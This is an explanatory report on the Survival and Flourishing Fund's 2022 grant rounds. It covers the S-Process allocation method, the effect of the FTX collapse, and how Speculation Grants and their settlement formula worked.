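# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2022 grant rounds and the FTX collapse

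## How did the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide who got money in 2022?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) evaluates grant applications from organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival and advises donors on which ones to fund. Many applicants work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity funded by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design its method of choosing grants. Other donors have joined some rounds, but Tallinn was the only donor in both 2022 rounds.

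The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mostly recommends grants and leaves the donor to pay them. It does keep a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity whose holder advises the charity where to send the money. But the figures in SFF's announcements are recommendations, not records of payment. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists the grants from the second round of that year, with the caution that some might not happen if Tallinn found them hard or slow to finalise, and that others might be added later. The list also has a separate column for the charity that receives the money. Many projects had no charitable status of their own and relied on a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds money on a project's behalf.

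### The S-Process

SFF decided its grants using the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". A small panel of Recommenders judges the applications, the donor (the Funder) judges the Recommenders, and software turns both sets of judgements into dollar amounts. Five Recommenders served in the first round of 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), and six in the second. Three of those six, Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant, agreed to be named publicly. SFF described the method in the same words for both rounds and for the previous one, in late 2021. Participants' fuller accounts of earlier rounds are therefore a fair guide to 2022, though details of the software may have changed.

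In the 2021 round, Tallinn listed suitable Recommenders, looking for varied views and a mix of new and returning people, then made the final selection partly at random. The panel first dealt with conflicts of interest. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the group concerned but could not fund it.

Each Recommender then drew a marginal value function for each application, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. Three settings determined its shape: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how far the line between those two points bent. The curve could stay level or fall, but never rise. Recommenders also drew one for an imaginary applicant named "hold", which stood for keeping the money until a later round. They read applications, interviewed some of the applicants and met several times to debate the largest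 disagreements, which the software picked out. They could keep redrawing their curves until the last meeting, when the figures were locked.

The Funder draws the same kind of curve for each Recommender, showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct the next dollar. In the 2021 round, the Recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least.

The software then simulates spending the budget, $1,000 at a time. It assigns each $1,000 to the Recommender whom the Funder's curves rank highest at that moment, and then to the applicant for whom that Recommender places the highest value on the next dollar, given what the applicant already has from all sources in the round. The software moves down the curves and repeats the step until the budget runs out. Because no money has changed hands, everyone can alter a curve and see what the change would do.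 At the end, the Funder makes final adjustments and can still make grants that the process did not endorse.

The software compares each Recommender's values only with that Recommender's other values, so someone who multiplied all their values by ten would gain nothing. For the same reason, the method cannot add up several people's enthusiasm for one project.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a Funder has $220,000 and trusts two Recommenders equally, so each directs $110,000. Three groups called Aspen, Birch and Cedar apply. The first Recommender loves Aspen and sees no value in Birch, the second holds the opposite view, and both think Cedar is fairly good. Each curve is a straight line that falls from the value of the first dollar to zero.

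| Applicant | First dollar, first Recommender | First dollar, second Recommender | Value reaches zero at | Result under the S-Process | Result if the curves were averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 10 | 0 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Birch | 0 | 10 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Cedar | 6 | 6 | $120,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The first Recommender starts by giving only to Aspen. After $80,000, the value of another dollar to Aspen has dropped from 10 to 6, which equals the value of the first dollar to Cedar. This Recommender then divides the remaining money between Aspen and Cedar. The second Recommender does the same with Birch and Cedar. When the budget runs out, Aspen and Birch have $100,000 each and Cedar has $20,000.

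Averaging the two Recommenders' curves would put Cedar first instead of Aspen. Aspen's first dollar would score 5, the mean of 10 and 0, while Cedar's would score 6. Cedar would receive three times as much as the S-Process gives it.

The grants also depend on how much the Funder trusts each Recommender. If the Funder sent $160,000 through the first Recommender and $60,000 through the second, Aspen would get $120,000, Birch $60,000 and Cedar $40,000. The second Recommender's opinion of Aspen hardly matters. If the lowest possible score is zero, as it was in 2021, Aspen still gets its $100,000 even if the second Recommender thinks it is dangerous and not merely useless, unless they persuade the first Recommender to change their mind.

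This has practical advantages. Not every Recommender has to study every application, and an unusual project needs to convince only one of them instead of a majority. The drawback is that a strong objection counts for no more than indifference.

### A Recommender's account of the 2021 round

The most detailed public description of the S-Process in practice comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender in the second half of 2021. That round had three Funders, while the 2022 rounds had one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names them as Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and the Casey and Family Foundation. It lists about $9.6 million in grants, almost $8.9 million of it from Tallinn. The call for applications, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), had estimated $8 million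 to $12 million.

Mowshowitz praised the other Recommenders, who he thought tried to report what they believed and did not manipulate the process. His complaints were mostly about time and incentives. The panel held four long meetings, but usually only one person looked into each applicant, and not for many hours. Some groups received six- or seven-figure sums on what he considered remarkably little evidence. Recommenders relied on reputations and what they already knew, which favoured insiders, especially groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. By his count, most of the money went to applicants with that movement's branding, although SFF has no formal tie to it.

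Mowshowitz also found that the curves favored large requests. By default, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line, reaching half its initial level at $500,000 for a group that could plausibly use $1 million, and at $50,000 for one that could use only $100,000. If the budget ran out at that level of value, the first group would get ten times as much as the second, even if the Recommender thought equally well of both. He therefore advised applicants to ask for a lot and have a credible plan for spending it.

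Mowshowitz also criticized the Aspen problem from the example above. He thought the AI Objectives Institute, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed for $485,000, would do active harm, but he could not stop the grant. At the start of the round, any Recommender could keep a grant off the public list but could not prevent the grant itself. The panel unanimously gave up this power because a Recommender who had it and did not use it would have seemed to endorse everything on the list. Mowshowitz proposed letting Recommenders enter negative scores. He also wanted the process to start by funding whatever most of the panel would have funded on their own, and he wanted paid staff to research the applicants in advance.

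The conflict rules also applied to him, keeping him from funding Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong. He often wrote there and had a close friend on the staff. He agreed with the recusal but believed it had cost Lightcone a fair amount of money. Lightcone still received a recommendation for $880,000 in that round.

This account comes from one openly partisan participant. Mowshowitz had deep disagreements with effective altruism and wrote that most of the panel did not share them, so his judgements of particular groups deserve caution. The points about large requests and unheard objections are more reliable because they follow from the rules.

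The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wrote in its 2022 announcements that its system generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and that the results do not represent the panel's average opinion. The same note had accompanied the 2021 results, so it was a statement of intent more than a reply to Mowshowitz. In 2022 SFF also put an asterisk beside any grant that a Recommender wished to disown, and one grant in the first round carried it. The asterisk addressed the worry about implied endorsement but did not stop the grant. Mowshowitz was a Recommender again in 2024 despite his criticism. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names him among twelve Recommenders, by then divided into three tracks.

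Mowshowitz wrote that in 2021 there was more money than good places to put it, and that any single Recommender with the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant mostly had to be better than nothing to be funded. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, he recalled few great opportunities in 2021 but found plenty in 2024. He attributed the earlier surplus largely to cryptocurrency, which had made several of the field's biggest donors rich.

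SFF could also pay faster than a round allows, through Speculation Grants. The fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* defines a Speculation Grant as an expedited grant that one person with a budget for the purpose can approve. SFF then counts the sum against whatever the next S-Process round recommends for the same group.

### The Future Fund and the failure of FTX

The Future Fund, a much larger crypto donor than SFF, opened for applications on 28 February 2022. It was the long-term programme of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, nearly fourteen times the total of SFF's late-2021 round. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million.

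Part of this money went out through regrantors, independent people given budgets to grant to others. The FTX Future Fund first invited 21 of them, offered budgets that typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars, and gave them about six months to spend the money. By April there were more than 100. Regrantors found their own projects, and the fund's staff screened each proposal, chiefly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and typically answered within 72 hours. As in the S-Process, a project needed only one enthusiastic backer, but a regrantor did not have to rank it against a full list of applicants or defend it to a panel. The fund kept the regrantors' names private. It was less willing to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already routinely supported, because it wanted to find new ones.

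The other two routes were an open call and grants that the fund's staff chose. The open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants worth $27 million. The staff chose only 25 grants, but these came to about $73 million, more than half of the total.

FTX failed within ten days. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in FTT, a token that FTX had issued. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. On 8 November FTX stopped withdrawals and Binance made a non-binding agreement to buy the company, but Binance pulled out the next day. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.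 On 11 November FTX and about 130 affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy in the United States, and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive.

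## What did the two 2022 rounds fund, and did the FTX collapse change them?

The first of SFF's two 2022 rounds, 2022-H1, took place in the first half of the year, well before FTX failed. The second, 2022-H2, was in its last weeks when FTX failed, since SFF planned to pay out the money by the end of November. Together, the rounds recommended about $18 million in grants from Tallinn. The estimates and announced totals below come from *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF's running page of notices. The other figures come from the lists of grants for each round.

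| | First round (H1) | Second round (H2) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | 5 | 6 |
| Listed grants | 32 | 28 |
| SFF's estimate beforehand | $5–10 million | about $8 million |
| Announced total | $8.063 million | $10 million |
| Sum of the listed grants | $8.588 million | $9.549 million |
| Median grant | $206,000 | $200,000 |
| Share going to the three largest | 32% | 40% |

The largest grant on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first-round list is $1,274,000 for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley. The next largest are $908,000 for Alpenglow, the company behind a British think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and $599,000 for Nonlinear, which supports new AI safety projects. The three largest grants on the second-round list are $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend; $1,000,000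 for Lightcone Infrastructure; and $653,000 for the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group. The Topos Institute is the only organisation on both lists.

The rounds differ in size only because of these top grants. Without the three largest, the first round's listed grants total $5.8 million and the second's total $5.7 million.

### The grants by field

SFF does not sort its grants by field, so the grouping in the next two tables is the author's own. It is based on each organisation's main work, and some of the choices are debatable. SFF describes almost every grant as "general support", and it names no project for one of them, $309,000 to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. "Institutions" here covers government, law, elections, public debate and the way science is organised.

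**First round, 2022-H1**

| Field | Total | Grants, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $2,281,000 (27%) | Redwood Research 1,274; Language Model Safety Fund 582; Alignment in Complex Systems research group 425 |
| AI governance and strategy | $38,000 (under 1%) | Organisers of AIES 2022, a conference on AI and ethics, 38 |
| Forecasting | $1,150,000 (13%) | Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute 461; Social Science Prediction Platform 346; Manifold Markets 343 |
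| Biosecurity | $513,000 (6%) | 1Day Sooner 500; Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative 13 |
| Institutions | $2,184,000 (25%) | Alpenglow 908; Convergent Research 389; Simon Institute for Longterm Governance 381; Charter Cities Institute 261; Earth Law Center 100; Goodly Institute 75; Good Science Project 70 |
| Community and donor advice | $669,000 (8%) | Nonlinear 599; Generation Pledge 70 |
| Other | $1,753,000 (20%) | Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience 400; Topos Institute 397; Median Group 250; Laboratory for Social Minds 244; Consequence Foundries 168; Rethink Priorities 150; Sentience Institute 50; Existential Risk Observatory 44; Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 15; Foresight Institute 15; MSSM Foundation 5; MISE Foundation 5; Cave Exploration Society 5; AddisCoder 5 |

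**Second round, 2022-H2**

| Field | Total | Grants, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $3,191,000 (33%) | Alignment Research Center 2,179; Fund for Alignment Research 524; Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs 170; BERI-CHAI collaboration 168; BERI-ALL collaboration 150 |
| AI governance and strategy | $1,052,000 (11%) | AI Impacts 546; SaferAI 214; Legal Priorities Project 115; The Future Society 84; Modeling Cooperation 83; Oxford China Policy Lab 10 |
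| Forecasting | none | |
| Biosecurity | none | |
| Institutions | $951,000 (10%) | Center for Election Science 437; PARPA 200; Constructive Dialogue Institute 196; Unite America Institute 68; Society Library 50 |
| Community and donor advice | $2,014,000 (21%) | Lightcone Infrastructure 1,000; Center for Applied Rationality 450; Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research 224; Longview Philanthropy 200; Rationality Meetups 140 |
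| Other | $2,341,000 (25%) | Topos Institute 653; Pronatalist.org 482; Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters 427; Whylome 345; University of Wisconsin–Madison 309; Scholarship Workshop 100; Elizabeth Van Nostrand 25 |

Funding for technical AI safety grew by about $900,000, but without the grant to the Alignment Research Center it would have fallen to about $1 million. Money for community groups tripled, and half of it went to Lightcone. Forecasting and biosecurity, which had received almost $1.7 million in the first round, received no grants in the second.

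The jump in AI governance is less certain. Alpenglow and the Simon Institute both worked on AI policy among other subjects. Counting Alpenglow alone under AI governance instead of "Institutions" would make the two rounds nearly equal in AI governance. AI Impacts, which studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, could also count as forecasting.

Under this grouping, the two AI fields together took 27% of the first round and 44% of the second. AI later dominated SFF's grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a tally by another author, assigns about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million to AI. In 2022, Tallinn's money also supported approval-voting campaigners, a caving society and a group that wants people to have more children.

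None of this shows that SFF changed its priorities between the rounds. Its lists include only successful applicants, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecasting groups were rejected or never applied. Many groups also seem to have applied once a year. Five organisations from the late-2021 list reappear in the second round of 2022, compared with only two, Alpenglow and Topos, in the first.

### One public objection

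One of the five first-round Recommenders publicly objected to the $100,000 grant to Earth Law Center, a group that campaigns for legal rights for nature. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) marks a grant with one asterisk for each objector, and this was the only first-round grant with an asterisk. SFF does not give the objector's name or reason.

Earth Law Center received a recommendation for another $24,000 in late 2023. No grant in the second round has an asterisk, but this is weak evidence that the Recommenders agreed, because a Recommender who thought a grant was worthless did not have to object publicly.

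### Why the totals do not match

The listed grants in the first round add up to about $525,000 more than the total SFF announced. In late 2021, the list and the announced total had matched to the nearest thousand dollars, so SFF most likely added or enlarged some grants after announcing the 2022 figure. SFF described each list as containing "most" of the final recommendations, which allows for such changes.

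In the second round, by contrast, the listed total ($9.549 million) is lower than the announced total ($10 million). The difference may just be rounding, since the announced figure is a whole number of millions. Some grants may also have fallen through, as SFF had warned they might.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's cumulative list of its grants since 2019 gives slightly different totals again. It shows $150,000 for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, instead of $200,000. It also shows larger amounts for five small first-round grants, because those groups had already received Speculation Grants that exceeded what the panel recommended. With those changes, the first round comes to $8.723 million and the second to $9.499 million.

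### Was the second round a response to FTX?

The second round as a whole was not a response to the collapse. SFF had announced the round and estimated its size, and the application deadline had passed, before FTX's troubles became public. Tallinn or the Recommenders may have changed particular grants at the end, but SFF's published records do not show whether they did.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) set the deadline at 30 August, a little over ten weeks before FTX's bankruptcy. Groups that applied by 23 August could also ask for a Speculation Grant of up to $200,000 from each person who approved it. SFF expected to decide most of these requests by 7 September and pay most of the grants by 11 October. The rest of the round's money was due by the end of November. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* gives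 nearly the same calendar for the previous year, with applications due on 23 August and payments at the end of November.

Six groups on the second-round list received Speculation Grants totaling about $667,000. If SFF kept to its calendar, it decided most of these grants two months before FTX failed.

An effect on the last part of the process is harder to rule out. Recommenders could redraw their curves until their final meeting, and SFF's pages on the round do not give the meeting's date. If they met after 8 November, when FTX stopped withdrawals, they could have raised their values for groups that had just lost money. Tallinn could make final adjustments after the meeting, but SFF had described the same power in the first round, so it is not evidence of an emergency measure. New applicants had little chance by then, because SFF welcomed late applications but did not require its evaluators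 to consider them.

#### The extra $2 million

The best evidence for an FTX effect is that the round paid out $2 million more than SFF had estimated. SFF did not explain the excess in its announcement of the total or on the round's page. If the announced total was rounded, the excess is closer to $1.5 million.

An excess of this size was normal for SFF. The announced total was 25% above the estimate, and the listed grants were 19% above it. Both rounds in 2020, long before the collapse, came out about 21% above the top of SFF's estimated range. SFF has continued to exceed its estimates since, by the most in its main round of 2026, which it puts at $63.64 million against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. SFF may have granted more in late 2022 simply because the panel found more good applications than SFF had expected.

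Tallinn's total giving for 2022 does not show whether the FTX collapse changed the rounds. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, made in 2020, covered his giving through 2024. For 2022 it required $19.9 million, or 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ETH, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*, published in May 2023, reported that he had made $23 million in grants, about $3 million more than the pledge required. The short post does not mention FTX, and the figure does not separate grants made before the collapse from those made after it.

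#### Groups that came back

Comparing the grants to the five groups on both the late-2021 and late-2022 lists is another way to look for an effect. If the collapse had led SFF to increase its support generally, most of these groups should have received more in late 2022.

| Group | Late 2021 | Late 2022 | Early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,733,000 |
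| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $979,000 | $427,000 | $1,159,000 |
| BERI-CHAI collaboration | $498,000 | $168,000 | $631,000 |
| Topos Institute | $450,000 | $653,000 | $69,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $83,000 | $83,000 | not listed |

Of the five grantees, two received more in late 2022 than a year earlier, two received less and one received the same. Their combined total fell from $2.89 million to $2.33 million, but Tallinn's grants to them rose slightly, from $2.14 million to $2.33 million. The total fell only because two other donors, who had provided $750,000 in 2021 for Lightcone and the BERI-CHAI collaboration, were absent. Even Lightcone, which had lost FTX money, received only a little more than a year earlier, and less than the $1,055,000 recommended for its forum LessWrong in early 2021.

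This is a small sample, and the groups' needs may have changed for other reasons. But the large increases for three of them came in early 2023, in the first round SFF held entirely after the collapse. SFF paid out $21 million in that round against an estimate of $10 million, exceeding its estimate by far more than it had in late 2022.

SFF responded to the collapse in November through its Speculation Grants. Tallinn doubled their budgets, citing "the recent extraordinary need". A commenter on the announcement, *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*, wrote that, as far as they knew, SFF was not increasing the budget for its main grant rounds and was bringing forward money from its next round, which it had not yet announced.

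## How did Speculation Grants work, and what did they do for projects that lost FTX money?

SFF's grant rounds took months, and some groups could not wait that long. In 2022 SFF and Tallinn gave about 20 volunteers their own budgets, totaling about $4 million, to approve faster grants. SFF called them Speculation Grantors and now calls them Speculators. Andrew Critch designed the process and its software with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure.

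The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists 24 early grants to 20 organisations, worth about $1.7 million. At least seven of the 20 teach mathematics, science or programming to young people, which differs from SFF's usual subjects. SFF cautioned that individuals had chosen these grants, so the list might not match its long-term vision.

### How SFF deducted the advance

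A Speculation Grant is an advance on the next round. Applicants still have to submit a full application, which the round's Recommenders evaluate after the money has gone out. If the amount recommended in the round is larger than the advance, SFF recommends paying the difference. Otherwise, the group keeps the advance and SFF recommends no further payment.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) printed both figures for nine groups in the first round of that year, including these three:

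| Group | Advance (Y) | Round's recommendation (Z) | Further payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Model Safety Fund | $340,000 | $582,000 | $242,000 | $582,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $80,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| AddisCoder | $30,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

For the Language Model Safety Fund, the advance changed only when it received the money. The Foresight Institute, which supports work on emerging technologies, kept $65,000 more than the panel wanted to give it.

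Five groups in that round kept a combined $135,000 more than their recommendations. The total may be larger, because 11 organisations on the early list, with $970,000 between them, are missing from the first-round results. The panel may have recommended nothing for them, or they may not have been in that round.

These guarantees cost more as the programme grew. In the second half of 2023, Speculation Grants exceeded the later recommendations by about $1.7 million, according to figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). SFF's panel recommended nothing during that period for Wytham Abbey, a conference centre near Oxford that had already received $275,000.

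### Impact futures

SFF wanted to give larger budgets to Speculators whose choices the panels admired. It therefore records an "impact future" for each Speculation Grant. This later adds to the Speculator's budget according to how highly the next round's panels value the grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund measures that value in "first dollars". The most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round counts as $1, and every other dollar counts for that much or less. A $50,000 grant can therefore be worth at most 50,000 first dollars. Tallinn then chooses a total sum for topping up budgets, the settlement budget, and the software divides it in proportion to value:

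- Settlement value = value of this grant × (settlement budget ÷ total value of all the grants under evaluation)
- New budget = old budget − grant + settlement value

In SFF's own example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. The next round values the grant at 33,000 first dollars. Tallinn sets the settlement budget at three times the total value of the grants, so Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000.

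Alice never receives this money herself. Her budget is a line in SFF's spreadsheet that shows how much weight SFF plans to give her suggestions. If she is also a Recommender in the round, the software removes her scores before valuing her grant. She competes with the other Speculators for shares of a fixed sum, and the programme grows only if Tallinn puts back more than the Speculators gave out.

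This version of the formula is from a page SFF last updated in February 2025. In its 2022 announcement, SFF said that budgets could rise or fall with impact futures, but did not explain the arithmetic. A commenter on a December 2022 post by SFF used two of the formula's terms, "fd_value" (the value in first dollars) and "settlement_budget", so the formula's main parts were probably in place by then. The multiplier of three is only an example.

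A Speculator thought AddisCoder, which teaches programming to secondary-school students in Ethiopia, deserved $30,000, but the panel recommended $5,000. If only that $5,000 counted towards settlement, a multiplier of three would have returned at most $15,000 to the Speculator's budget. SFF lets Speculators back projects that they expect a panel to undervalue, as long as they accept a smaller budget afterwards.

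### Does the formula reward dangerous bets?

The same commenter saw a problem with the formula if a grant's value could not fall below zero. A Speculator who wanted a bigger budget might fund a project that had, say, a 10% chance of looking far better than all the other grants combined, even if it would do more harm than good on average. A disaster would reduce the Speculator's budget no more than a harmless failure would. The commenter added that this could worsen the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic of many people who can each act alone may go ahead with something the others rightly consider a mistake.

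For example, suppose 20 Speculators each grant $50,000 and Tallinn sets the settlement budget at $1 million. If all the grants are equally good, each Speculator gets $50,000 back. Now suppose one of them funds a risky project instead. There is a 10% chance that the panel will value each dollar given to that project at 100 times a dollar given to the others, and a 90% chance that the project will do harm and score zero.

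If the gamble succeeds, it is worth 50,000 first dollars. Each of the other 19 grants is then worth only 500, because the scale depends on the best dollar in the round. The gambler receives 84% of the settlement budget, about $840,000. Averaged over success and failure, the gamble returns about $84,000 regardless of the size of the harm, compared with $50,000 for the safe choice.

The temptation to gamble depends on how many Speculators share the settlement budget. With ten Speculators and a $500,000 budget, the same gamble would return about $46,000 on average, so the safe grant would be better. With 40 Speculators and $2 million, the gamble would return about $144,000.

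SFF does describe some safeguards. Speculators only make recommendations, which SFF can decline, and they are supposed to tell one another their decisions. SFF also warns that recommending a grant the panel rates poorly can hurt a Speculator's reputation, and it reserves the right to change the settlement rules if they cause problems. The power to decline is the most useful safeguard because it lets SFF stop a dangerous project before the money goes out.

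Even with these safeguards, a Speculator loses no more by making a harmful grant than by making a useless one. Allowing negative scores would not be enough to fix the formula, because it divides by the total value of the grants, which could then be zero or negative. The objection is right about the arithmetic but weaker as a prediction of how people will behave. A Speculator whose gamble succeeds gains only more money to give away, and someone who cares about doing good with that money has a reason not to fund harm.

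### The response to FTX

In November 2022, an Effective Altruism Forum post announced Tallinn's doubling of the Speculators' budgets and invited Future Fund grantees to apply. After numerous organisations emailed to ask about fast funding, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published its own post, *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. It dates from about 5 to 9 December, since a forum digest for the week of 5 December includes it and a comment from 9 December links to it.

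SFF's post put the combined budget at about $10 million, up from $4 million at the start. Doubling $4 million gives only $8 million, so either the budgets had grown before November or Tallinn more than doubled them.

The larger Speculation Grant budgets did not necessarily increase total funding for the field, because SFF deducted each grant from whatever its next round recommended for the same group. As one commenter replied, SFF was bringing forward money from that round. If a group that had lost FTX money received $150,000 in December and the next round recommended $400,000 for it, SFF would then pay another $250,000. The group would end up with the same $400,000 as it would have had without the advance, but it would have some of the money months earlier, when it had salaries to pay. Only an advance larger than the later recommendation would raise the total.

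SFF's plans at the time fit this reading. Its *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that the next round would be about the same size as the one just ended. SFF ended up paying out more than twice that amount, although it did not say whether FTX was the reason. The round also had a second Funder, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI and other technologies.

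A Speculator could approve a request within about a week. But for requests made by the round's cut-off of 23 January 2023, SFF expected to make most decisions by 7 February and send most of the money by 14 March, four months after FTX's bankruptcy. Each Speculator could approve at most $200,000 per request, the same limit as before the collapse.

SFF could also pay only charities and projects hosted by charities. This excluded most individuals, such as independent researchers living on a Future Fund grant, unless they found a fiscal sponsor. In its second 2022 round, for example, SFF listed a $13,680 advance for the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand, with the Center for Applied Rationality receiving the money.

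### Other emergency offers

Two other organisations made offers to Future Fund grantees in mid-November. Nonlinear, which had received an SFF grant earlier that year, posted its offer on 13 November. Open Philanthropy published *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* at around the same time. It was a much larger grant-maker, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

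| | SFF Speculation Grants | Open Philanthropy | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Charities and projects hosted by charities | Affected grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community | Future Fund grantees in need of bridge funding |
| Size | Up to $200,000 from each Speculator | No stated limit | Under $10,000 |
| Speed | From one week | Urgent cases first, others within about six weeks | "ASAP", after a ten-minute form |

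Open Philanthropy had the broadest offer. It invited applications from groups still waiting for Future Fund money and from groups that had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It planned to judge applications by its usual standard, which it expected to raise, and warned that it might reject a sizeable share. It also did not expect to guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which are legal demands by a bankrupt firm for the return of money it has paid out. Five months later, a reader asked in the discussion how many grants the call had led to, and nobody answered there.

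Nonlinear had only a small budget, from its own staff and other donors, and was asking for more money. Its offer suited smaller needs than SFF's, such as one person's rent for a month rather than an organisation's payroll. Nonlinear later closed its applications and directed people to Open Philanthropy and SFF.

### Which stranded projects did SFF help?

No public record identifies them. Most advances made after the collapse should appear in the next round's results, since that is where SFF would have deducted them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) shows 11 advances to ten organisations, totalling $2.17 million:

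| Recipient | Advance | Round's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Church Lab Meiosis Team | $401,000 | $700,000 |
| FAR AI, for its Labs project | $380,000 | $1,063,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $315,000 | $116,000 |
| PIBBSS | $200,000 | $460,000 |
| FAR AI | $170,000 | $2,028,000 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies, AI Governance Project | $155,000 | $291,000 |
| BERI-CHAI collaboration | $150,000 | $631,000 |
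| AI Objectives Institute | $140,000 | $492,000 |
| Roman Yampolskiy's research group, University of Louisville | $115,000 | $274,000 |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $75,000 | $379,000 |
| Topos Institute | $69,000 | $69,000 |

SFF gives no dates for these advances and does not connect any of them to FTX. Some could have been made before FTX collapsed in November but too late for the previous round. At least six of the ten organisations had already received SFF recommendations or advances, so they had reasons to apply whether or not they had lost money.

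Identifying a rescue would require knowing how much the FTX Future Fund still owed a group and when SFF approved the advance. Comparing these names with the Future Fund's published grants is not enough, because a group on both lists might have received its Future Fund money in full before the collapse. Lightcone is a stronger candidate, since it had lost FTX money and received a $400,000 advance, but that advance belongs to the second 2022 round and also has no date.

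The totals suggest that the emergency spending was modest. The listed advances used less than a quarter of the $10 million available, although the list may omit advances to groups for which the panel recommended nothing. Only the Centre for the Governance of AI received more in advance than the panel recommended, by $199,000. The other ten advances delivered money sooner but did not add to what SFF had agreed to give.

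### How the programme changed

The programme kept growing after the emergency, and by February 2025 SFF had about 40 Speculators with about $20 million between them. Tallinn still paid for all the grants. The 18 Speculators who had agreed to be named included Critch, Habryka, Mowshowitz and Yampolskiy. Some of them led groups that had received SFF money, and SFF's published description of the programme includes no conflict-of-interest rule for choosing Speculation Grants.

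Speculation Grants also became the usual way into SFF's main rounds. In 2022 they were an option for groups that applied early, and one enthusiastic Speculator could get a group its money sooner. Now an applicant needs one to be guaranteed consideration by a panel, and submitting the application form automatically requests one. A Recommender can add an application without one, but this is rare.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reported in 2026 that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Most applications that no Speculator funded were never evaluated, so the success rate among all applicants was lower. SFF does not give the number who applied.

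In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) opened separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Speculators can now send an application to the panel for one of these rounds even if the applicant did not ask for it. SFF now lists Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a source of many of the 2026 grants.

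## What did SFF's money pay for at Lightcone Infrastructure?

SFF's $1 million for Lightcone Infrastructure in the second 2022 round was general support, so Lightcone could spend it on any of its work. No public record ties any of it to a particular project, but Lightcone has published enough about its finances to show roughly which donors paid for what. In 2022 it ran LessWrong and a related forum for AI alignment research, rented a shared office in Berkeley, and bought a run-down hotel nearby.

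### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone opened the offices in August 2021 for people working on AI safety, effective altruism and related causes. It rented rooms from WeWork, a company that lets furnished offices on short terms. This let it open within three weeks, but it estimated that the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured. FAR AI and AI Impacts also received SFF grants in the second 2022 round.

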